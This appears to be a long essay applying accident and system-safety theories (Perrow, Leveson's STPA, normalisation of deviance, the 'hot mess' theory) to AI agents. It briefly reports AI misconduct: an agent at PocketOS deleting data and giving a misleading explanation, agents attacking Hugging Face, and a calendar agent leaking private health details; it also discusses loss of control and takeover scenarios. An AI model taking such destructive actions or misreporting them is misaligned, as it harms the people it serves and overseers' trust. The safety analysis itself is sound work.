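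The operators' training then made the accident worse. Emergency pumps had started to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control and might damage the system. So about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, one of the operators switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They also began to drain water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, at one point 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through the drain line, while only 50 were coming in.

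The crew had plenty of clues. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, but a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew was used to readings of around 200. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew switched the pumps off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

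Perrow's explanation, as *Book Review* summarises it, is that people in a confusing situation have to start from a guess. If the first few results fit the guess, they forget that it was one, and later evidence against it just puzzles them. At 6:22 somebody finally closed a backup valve behind the stuck one. Perrow credits the insight of a person who had just arrived and didn't share the crew's picture of events. That would fit his explanation, but one operator testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. More than half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC reports that the release had negligible effects on anyone's physical health.

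### Complexity and coupling

In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six "human, design and mechanical failures". The count evidently depends on the source, but the accident did need a combination of failures. If the relief valve had closed, or if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the event would have been a minor nuisance for the plant's owner.

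Perrow traced the danger to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. A leak into an air line stopped the water pumps, and boiling in one vessel raised the gauge on another. Perrow lists features that cause such effects, including shared connections, feedback loops, controls that interfere with each other, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly. He calls systems without these features "linear". On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

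Complex machines are hard to analyse because the number of possible combinations of parts grows much faster than the number of parts. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Failure modes and effects analysis examines parts one at a time. Most combinations are harmless, but an engineer can't tell which ones are dangerous without examining them.

The other property is tight coupling, a lack of slack that lets trouble in one part reach others before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, all four failures on Perrow's list happened within the first 13 seconds. Cooling the core could not be delayed while the crew thought, and nothing could substitute for the water. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause the work, change the order of the steps or find a replacement.

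Together the two properties give four kinds of system:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they rarely do much damage, because another teacher can take over a class and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Only the nuclear plant's cell combines unexpected interactions with no time to understand them, and Perrow expected normal accidents mainly there. He thought that accidents from the failure of a single component were far more common overall, and preventable. Factory presses belong with most manufacturing in the bottom left cell, so Perrow's theory gives no reason to doubt that ordinary safety engineering works for them.

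A normal accident can be almost certain across an industry but unlikely at any one plant. If a plant has a probability p of such an accident each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability over 30 years is about 3 per cent for one plant and more than 99.99 per cent for 400 such plants, if they are independent of each other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites critics who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes", since the expected wait may be far longer than the life of the system.

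Catastrophes are rarer still, because they also require unfavourable surroundings. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases with similar potential in the United States over 20 years. None coincided with the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly, such as a large population nearby that had no warning.

### Safeguards that add risk

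Perrow thought that installing more backups and better alarms in response to Three Mile Island could backfire. According to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents*, precautions add complexity, which may create new categories of accident. The summary gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

A safeguard is one more part that can fail, and it can interact with the others. If it gives false reassurance, it may be worse than no safeguard. The crew at Three Mile Island might have checked the relief valve sooner if the panel had had no light for it. Safeguards also change how people behave. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* how this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its rocket joints had a second rubber seal in case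 the primary one failed. Managers agreed to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal, but the failure of the primary seal caused the second to fail too.

In the press example, adding a second guard cut injuries from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose the second guard also causes new accidents, perhaps because operators become careless, at a rate of 10⁻³ a year. The total is then slightly more than 10⁻³, so the guard makes the press about ten times safer instead of a thousand times. It would have to cause almost 10⁻² injuries a year before removing it made the press safer. Perrow's argument therefore shows that the calculated benefit of an extra safeguard is often too high, and that the error grows as designers add more safeguards, but it doesn't show that safeguards usually do more harm than good.

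Williams and Yampolskiy apply the point to software that explains why an AI system failed. They cite two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings further confused the operators. They argue that an AI system that reports only that something is wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. The PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion it carried out could mislead people in the same way.

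### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers: tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires local control and improvisation, because only people close to the machinery can work out what is going on. The operators at Three Mile Island exposed the reactor core by responding quickly and as they had been trained to.

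Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini thought that some organisations, which they called high reliability organisations, had solved this dilemma. According to Leveson and colleagues, the evidence came from places such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle great hazards with very few accidents. These organisations put safety first, train constantly and pay attention to small problems. Everyone shares the same goals, and individuals can act on their own when they see danger. A carrier has a strict chain of command, for example, but even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

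The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear weapons system, an organisation with strong reasons to be careful. According to Perrow, Sagan examined its accidents and near misses and found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, units often failed to learn from accidents, and rival groups put their own interests ahead of safety. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, describes a false alarm in 1979 that led the United States to begin preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack. Data from a training tape had entered the missile warning computers at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station.

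Near misses can't settle the dispute, however. Leveson and colleagues point out that because no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, readers can take Sagan's record of near misses as evidence of either astonishing luck or robust defences. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how likely each near miss was to end in disaster.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to reconcile high reliability theory with Perrow's theory. On this account, organisations start out careful, but a good safety record makes people complacent, and daily practice slowly departs from the written procedures. Nothing bad happens until an emergency demands close coordination that nobody has practised. High reliability theory would then describe the years before the accident, and Perrow's theory would describe the accident itself. This is plausible, but it makes high reliability theory very hard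 to refute, because its supporters can say after any accident that the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable.

The organisations the optimists studied differ from AI developers in discouraging ways. La Porte and Consolini wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and relatively stable technical processes. AI developers replace their models often and can't fully explain how any of them works. The sailor's right to abort a landing is easier to copy. A company can let any employee stop an AI agent, which is usually safe unless the agent is halfway through a task such as moving a database.

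### Where AI systems belong

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties. They are opaque, so when something goes wrong it may be unclear whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data or a malicious input. They can also act faster than a person can intervene, especially when they run on networks or trade against each other in financial markets. Automatic fail-safes and monitoring software add more parts that can fail unnoticed.

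Some of the problems come from people's incentives. A developer with a deadline has little reason to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret because the details would reveal how its system works. Competition makes both problems worse and rewards speed. Maas is most worried about military AI, where opposing automated systems might set off an escalation that neither side wanted.

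Maas also points out that it may be unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque AI system, so an organisation might get few warnings before a serious failure. By contrast, the operator of a press knows when it has almost closed on a hand. Maas does make exceptions, such as algorithms that advise on prison sentences. These can do serious harm if their training data are biased, but courts act slowly enough for somebody to look for errors first. Maas suggests that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power, but infers this from these properties, without accident statistics.

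Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a scoring scheme. An assessor rates coupling and complexity for each thing that the AI system controls, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. The assessor also estimates how quickly the system's outputs take effect, how well people can observe the system, how often anyone checks it, and how easily they could correct a mistake. The assessor scores potential damage separately. For the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner, the accident risk is medium and the damage is low. Williams and Yampolskiy expected at most a few hundred dollars of damage per robot, but they add that a similar machine got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

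Their most striking rating is for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. They score it high on both coupling and complexity, because social networks are fast and unpredictable, so they rate its accident risk as catastrophic. The actual damage was to Microsoft's reputation. Tay is also a doubtful example of an accident, because users deliberately manipulated it into producing hate speech.

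In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of the time with universities, as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected several models. They expected AI to become more tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant, as developers linked models to each other and to outside services. Agents that use tools have since made such links common.

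Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with modest skills can download a model and build with it. AI systems are also incomplete, in that they reach only a certain level of accuracy and often do less well on inputs that differ from their training data, whereas nobody would run a nuclear plant that worked only 80 per cent of the time. Availability increases the number of systems in which an unlucky combination of failures can occur, like the 400 plants in the calculation above, and incompleteness adds small failures that can combine, but neither changes how the parts of a single system interact.

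By these criteria, a standalone chatbot belongs with the university. Its workings are obscure, but its answer is only text until a person acts on it, and that person can check it, ignore it or wait before acting. The same model with tools belongs much closer to the nuclear plant. It can change files and accounts directly, each result becomes the input for its next step, and a mistake may reach several systems before anybody has read the log. The damage at PocketOS took nine seconds. The classification therefore has to cover the whole system around the model.

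This also means that people can move a system from one cell to another. Air traffic controllers loosened their system's coupling with narrow routes and rules that keep aircraft apart. Railway similarly loosened its coupling by making every deletion wait 48 hours. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms each operation. A company tightens the coupling when it removes such approvals, and adds complexity when it connects an agent to more services or lets agents hand work to one another. Experience can reduce complexity, since operators learn to anticipate what once surprised them, but a new model version may make some of that experience useless.

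A confirmation screen loosens the coupling only if somebody reads it. Maas warns that people who supervise a usually reliable system come to trust it without question and may approve incorrect requests out of habit. An agent that asks for permission two hundred times a day may therefore be tightly coupled in practice, even though its confirmation step makes it look loosely coupled.

### Testing the theory

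Critics often complain that no accident could refute Perrow's theory. He placed whole industries on his chart by judgement, and he admitted a "possible circularity" in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have inferred that a system was complex and tightly coupled partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. Leveson and colleagues also object that accident rates don't follow the chart. Commercial flying is very safe even though Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and mining is dangerous even though he classed it as linear.

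Mining is a weak counterexample to Perrow's theory, because he attributed most mining accidents to single-component failures. Aviation doesn't refute the theory either, since he expected normal accidents to be rare. But if the theory allows low accident rates in complex, tightly coupled systems and high rates in others, overall rates can't test it. In a better test, assessors would score systems for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, and researchers would then compare how many of each system's accidents came from unforeseen interactions. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and that their results supported him. This is encouraging but covers only one industry. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI, and the scores that Williams and Yampolskiy give are their own estimates.

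Perrow's theory has real content because he ruled some cases out. Bianchi and colleagues describe Chernobyl as unfolding much as he had outlined, but Perrow himself concluded that Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers or workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. His theory therefore does not explain the most famous disasters of the years after his book.

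Ding supports this point with the Patriot, an American air defence system that fits Perrow's description well. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. Since the cause was known and a fix existed, the system's structure did not make the failure inevitable.

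The evidence from the 2003 Iraq war is more mixed. Three of the Patriot's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. A battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. An American F-16 pilot then destroyed a battery whose radar had locked on to his plane. Later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In the F/A-18 case, Patriot radars close to one another were following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false missile tracks. Ding accepts that this interaction was relatively unpredictable, which fits Perrow's theory. But tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the problem had not been fixed.

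Ding's own explanation is that military contractors often consult the people who will use the software only when it is almost finished and too expensive to change. The main evidence is a handful of American cases, which is not enough to conclude that most software accidents happen this way. But the cases do show that a complex and tightly coupled system can fail for an ordinary reason, so finding complexity and tight coupling in a system is not enough to explain why it failed.

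The same caution applies to PocketOS. In Perrow's purest cases nobody has done anything seriously wrong, but people in this case had neglected precautions that were decades old. It resembles a small Three Mile Island only in that it combined several faults that were each harmless on most days: mismatched credentials, a stray token, excessive permissions and an interface with no delay. One historian has called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a normal accident, which also raises the question of whether people had neglected known precautions.

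### What the theory predicts about AI

Other accounts of accidents imply that people could eventually correct the causes. If ordinary safety engineering is right, investigators of AI accidents should find known hazards and missing guards. Ding would expect known defects that the developers never got round to fixing, and the high reliability theorists would look for poorly trained staff or a weak safety culture. Perrow's theory allows for all of these but predicts that some accidents will still happen after companies have corrected these causes. Investigators of those accidents should find that several familiar faults combined in a way nobody had considered, and that operators misunderstood the situation until it was too late.

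The theory also predicts where such accidents will happen. A model that rarely causes them as a chatbot should cause more of them as an agent with many connections, even if its answers are equally accurate in both roles. More accurate models should make the accidents rarer but not eliminate them. As companies add monitoring software and automatic shutdowns, these safeguards should begin contributing to accidents. If investigators instead keep tracing each agent accident to a single uncorrected defect, that would count against applying Perrow's theory to AI.

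For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow recommended giving them up, scaling them back sharply or redesigning them with simpler interactions and more slack. Bianchi and colleagues think that abandoning AI is not an option, which leaves the other two. Leveson and colleagues go further and argue that accidents are not inevitable in any industry, since engineers can usually choose how tightly coupled a design is. Slack is easier to add to software than to a reactor, as Railway's delay shows, but an agent that must wait for approval before every command loses much of the speed that made it worth using.

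## The view that accidents are failures of control, not of parts

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 looks like a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the lander's parts probably all worked but combined in a way their designers had not expected. In her approach to system safety, Nancy Leveson attributes accidents to unenforced limits rather than broken parts. She is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks engineers can find the limits a system needs before an accident happens.

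### A false touchdown

The lander was meant to descend on a parachute and then on rocket engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them off as soon as any one leg's sensor signalled contact.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor give a false signal for up to about 30 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and kept the record after the signal stopped. At 40 metres, where the software was due to start using the touchdown data, it first checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, so it acted on the stored record and cut the engines. Casani (2000),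 who chaired the official review, put the impact speed at about 22 metres a second, compared with a planned 2.4, in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account rests on tests and a study of the software. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) can't rule out other causes but finds "little doubt" about this one. In two trials, engineers unfolded all three legs of a similar lander under Martian conditions. Three of the six leg signals would have stopped the engines, with at least one in each trial.

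Suppose, on that thin evidence, that each leg had an even chance of giving a long enough false signal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so is then

1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8.

If the software had waited for two legs to agree, the chance of acting on a false touchdown signal would have been 1/2, but the engines might then have stopped too late to keep the lander upright. The three sensors protected the lander against missing a real touchdown but made it more likely to act on a false one.

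The parts met their specifications, but the programmers' specification lacked one of the system requirements. Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, so this requirement barred the software from using touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. Even the original requirement did not mention the false signals. According to JPL, the programmers neither guarded against them nor tested for them. For the next lander, engineers corrected the fault with one line of code that reset the stored record.

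Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses that people have decided are unacceptable. The lander's software was unsafe even though it was reliable, since the same readings would have made it cut the engines every time. A press with a dead motor is unreliable but safe. ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), published by NASA, describes the main concern of system safety as managing hazards rather than eliminating component failures.

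### Controllers and what they believe

Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* argues that traditional accident models suit failures of physical devices in relatively simple systems, but are less useful for software, organisational culture and human decisions. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and can't be found by inspecting the parts separately. For example, cutting a lander's engines keeps it upright on the ground but destroys it at 40 metres, so the action is neither safe nor dangerous in itself.

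In STAMP, a controller is anything that acts on a process to keep it within limits, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a regulator. It issues commands, called control actions, receives feedback, and has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. An accident happens when controllers fail to enforce a limit, called a safety constraint, often because a process model is wrong. The lander's process model included a stored value for each leg, and at least one of these values probably indicated touchdown while the lander was still more than a kilometre above the ground. At Three Mile Island the process model was in the operators' heads, and they wrongly believed that the core had plenty of water.

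Controllers also control one another, from software up through engineers and managers to regulators, and feedback can fail at any of these levels. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals from the lander's legs. Two weeks later, programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In 1998 a test of the legs with the flight software running missed the problem because the sensors were miswired. Technicians corrected the wiring but never repeated the test. Adding the missing line of code would have fixed only one lander, so an investigator following Leveson would also have changed how test results reached the programmers.

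After an accident, though, one can nearly always name a limit that nobody enforced, so STAMP's ability to describe the lander's loss is weak evidence for the model. An older method had even identified the hazard before the landing, when a team of more than 50 experts drew up a fault tree that listed a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them, but that description turned out to be wrong.

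### Between Perrow and the optimists

Leveson and her colleagues argue that both Perrow and the high reliability theorists confuse reliability with safety. An organisation can carry out a dangerous procedure very reliably. Backups, which Perrow distrusted and the theorists valued, are little help when the specification is wrong. For example, a second computer running the same software would have cut the lander's engines at the same moment as the first.

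People disagree about whether more safeguards make a complex system safer or just more complex. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises and endorses Leveson's answer. Extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Controls added as an afterthought gradually stop matching the real system. The best remedy is to redesign the system to remove the hazard, because this reduces both risk and complexity.

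Perrow could reply that the interactions he worried about are the ones missing from the engineers' model. Leveson can answer him only if the model is good enough to reveal most of the dangerous interactions. Whether engineers can build such a model depends on the system, and so does the usefulness of her method.

### Analysing a coding agent in four steps

The method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Imagine a company that sells theatre tickets and lets a coding agent change its live database. A developer gives the agent tasks, and a program called a gateway passes the agent's commands to the database and returns the results.

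In the first step, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and then the hazards that could cause them (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). For example, the ticket company could permanently lose its customers' bookings or be unable to sell tickets. One hazard is that some bookings are missing from the live database and no backup contains them. Another is that the sales program and the database no longer match, so new bookings fail. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For the first hazard, the constraint is that nobody may delete a booking unless a usable backup contains it.

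The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who can command what and what feedback they get. The developer can set tasks, approve commands and stop the agent. The agent sends commands through the gateway and gets back results and error messages. A separate service makes the backups and reports to the operations team. The map already shows a problem, because neither the agent nor the gateway has a way to check whether a usable backup exists.

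In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways it could be unsafe. The fourth step is to work out how each of them might come about. For the agent's commands to change the live database, the results might include these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | The agent installs a sales program that needs a new column, but never adds the column to the live database | It added the column to a test copy, and the gateway's reply did not say which database had changed |
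| The agent gives it when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes a table of bookings that the company still needs | The table's name ends in "old", and the only program that uses it belongs to another team and runs once a month |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old table before the backup is complete | The backup service replied "started", and the agent went on as if it had replied "finished" |
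| The command stops too soon or runs too long | The agent moves only half the bookings to a new table | The gateway cuts off every command after ten minutes without returning an error |

No part breaks in any of these cases, and the agent doesn't break a rule or pursue a strange goal. Most of the remedies are outside the model. The gateway can name the database in every reply, and refuse a deletion until the backup service confirms that it has restored the data in a trial. It can also run each change as a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. The monthly program is harder to deal with, because nothing the agent can see shows that anyone uses the table. The company could hide old tables before deleting them, but it would have to wait more than a month, because a 48-hour delay like Railway's would probably end before anyone noticed the table was missing.

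The analyst repeats the third step for the developer's commands, including the command to stop the agent. Stopping it halfway through moving the bookings creates the same hazard as the ten-minute limit. Examining the stop command is an advantage of the method, because people tend to assume that an emergency stop is always safe.

STPA doesn't produce accident probabilities. Kroll and colleagues report that Leveson developed STAMP partly because she thinks such probabilities are unknowable. Analysts therefore avoid the false precision of a made-up failure rate, but a company with two hundred scenarios and money to fix twenty still has to choose among them. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most and following only the unsafe actions that could cause them, which ranks scenarios by severity but not by likelihood.

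### What researchers have found with it

Engineers have used STPA for years in aviation, cars and railways. Mylius also cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. Google estimated that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had found the defects they identified earlier. Google made this estimate in hindsight, but it suggests that the method works on large software systems and need not take much staff time.

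Applications to AI are newer. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar and sending email are harmless on their own, and the harm comes from putting information from the calendar into the email.

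Doshi and colleagues turn the hazard into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce: no email may contain information that is private to someone other than the recipient. A second rule requires the agent to notify every participant after each change. They describe the tools and rules in a formal language and have a program search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly finds leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent can still reschedule meetings. This result is much stronger than a list of possible hazards, but it holds only for a mathematical model of one small agent and assumes that every piece of information has a correct privacy label.

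In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list ways a person supervising an AI system could lose control of it. They expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially troublesome, because AI can act much faster than its supervisor. Their list covers one simple arrangement and leaves out systems with several agents. Mylius applied STPA to safeguards around an AI agent inside a company and found causes that a published sketch of the safety argument had not spelled out, though its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. Neither study compares STPA with another systematic method, and Mylius accepts that other methods might find the same causes.

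Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has argued for several years that AI needs system safety. His group's latest study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), examines software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who gets welfare benefits. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and the ombudsmen who handle citizens' complaints. Together they identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as a citizen being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study shows the value of asking people outside the engineering team. But the software applies written legal rules, so the study can't show whether STPA works on a learned model.

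Mylius hopes that language models will take over part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as a report being emailed before its errors are resolved. An engineer who relies on such a tool therefore adds another controller to the map.

### Accurate models in unsafe systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that no AUC value makes a system safe, because AUC describes only the model. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The paper's title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

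Their best example is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill people were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have done the same. Like the lander's software, the hospitals' model met a specification that did not match what people needed.

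Kroll and colleagues trace disasters to organisational habits such as permanent haste and a dislike of bad news, and recommend giving critics real authority. They also describe the error budget, a practice from large internet companies in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and delay new features once it has used that up. A target of 99.9 per cent availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. This shows that software companies can restrain themselves, but here they have a financial reason to do so, because downtime costs them money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure is necessary.

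They also dismiss questions about risk "from AI" and want the field to focus on present harms. System safety requires neither, since Barrett and colleagues use the same theory and include human extinction among the losses an analyst might list.

### How warnings become normal

Leveson's model includes managers among the controllers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and explained how managers' picture of a system can become wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because they feared the cold would make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Their managers and NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

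Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and people took this as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has followed. By the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, although the burden of proof should have been on NASA.

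The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a disaster, but the damaged seals were better evidence of the danger than those flights were of safety. The flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because even if each launch had independently carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues applied the idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They describe four mechanisms: competition makes safety work look like delay, each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve, warnings may fail to reach the people who decide, and companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. As signs of this, they cite safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products came before safety, and OpenAI's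 report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

This argument rests on parallels. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and write that "consistency is not proof". The resignations and rewritten policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. Their three historical cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations drift in this way without harm. The parallel is also imperfect because engineers could measure the damage to a rubber seal, while near misses in AI may be hard to recognise, as Maas warned.

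They do propose a way to find evidence. Researchers could collect every published version of the companies' safety policies and record what changed and when. Changes should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, and should loosen the rules after a competitor's release if deviance is becoming normal. Most of the documents are public, so researchers could do this now.

### Systems that nobody can fully describe

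STPA requires the analyst to supply the limits that the system has to respect and a model of the process under control. For a general-purpose AI agent, both are incomplete. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. The ticket company could write down what must never happen to its bookings, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't do that for every task.

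The third step runs into a similar problem. On the lander, "cut the engines" was one specific action. A coding agent that can run any program has, in a sense, one control action, "run a program", which covers almost everything a computer can do. An analyst can ask the four questions about it, but the answers will either be very general or cover only a few of the possible cases. The fourth step is also harder. The lander's incorrect information was in one stored value, which investigators could read and engineers could reset. Nobody can reliably find a language model's representation of a database among billions of weights, so the analyst has to guess why the agent might go wrong.

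Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA already copes with people, who are also opaque and sometimes deceptive, and with large organisations that know far more than the executives who direct them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a controller has to be transparent. But analysts know a good deal about people from experience, such as how fast they work and what mistakes they make when tired, and they have much less experience of any particular AI model.

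A more practical answer, and the usual one in safety engineering, is to rely on safeguards outside the model. If the analyst assumes that the agent will at some point send any command its permissions allow, the control structure needs a complete description of only the permissions and what they affect, which engineers can write if they keep the permissions narrow. But some harms are hard for a program outside the model to detect. It can check whether a backup exists, but it can't reliably tell whether a meeting title such as "Lunch with Dr Meyer" reveals an illness.

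When engineers can't state a checkable limit, system safety gives stricter advice than most AI developers would welcome. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* concludes that "unassurable technologies like AI" should not be used in nuclear command systems. Barrett and colleagues likewise think modelling a system can be worthwhile even if it only shows that nobody could control it, because the designers would then know not to build it.

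## The view that capable AI fails incoherently

Engineers can put guards around an AI model without knowing why it fails, but how closely its failures resemble machine accidents depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. A model that keeps pursuing something its developers didn't want is more like a disobedient employee. The resemblance to machine accidents is closer when the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next and serve no purpose. The "hot mess" theory predicts that as AI becomes more capable, more of its failures will be erratic like this.

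### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The theory comes from an essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who suspected that more intelligence generally brings less coherence. A well-known fear is that a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would overthrow governments and cover the planet with factories. To do that, the machine would have to pursue one goal more consistently than any person or institution does, and Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether it would. People seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet they contradict themselves, change their aims and sabotage their own plans.

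He tested this with 14 volunteers he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. One volunteer both listed and sorted. They didn't know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

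The survey measured opinions, and the volunteers disagreed greatly about coherence, so they may not have been ranking the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less coherent because people understand fewer of its actions. He calls the survey a pilot experiment.

Less coherence wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, either. By his rough formula, an agent's effectiveness is its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows tenfold while the share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. A response to the essay, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, recommends asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

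The essay also linked incoherence to risks "more in line with industrial accidents or misinformation", and consistent pursuit of a wrong goal to the risk of human extinction. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to give more warning, because an erratic model is erratic at every stage of its development, whereas a consistent one may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with what people want.

### Bias and variance

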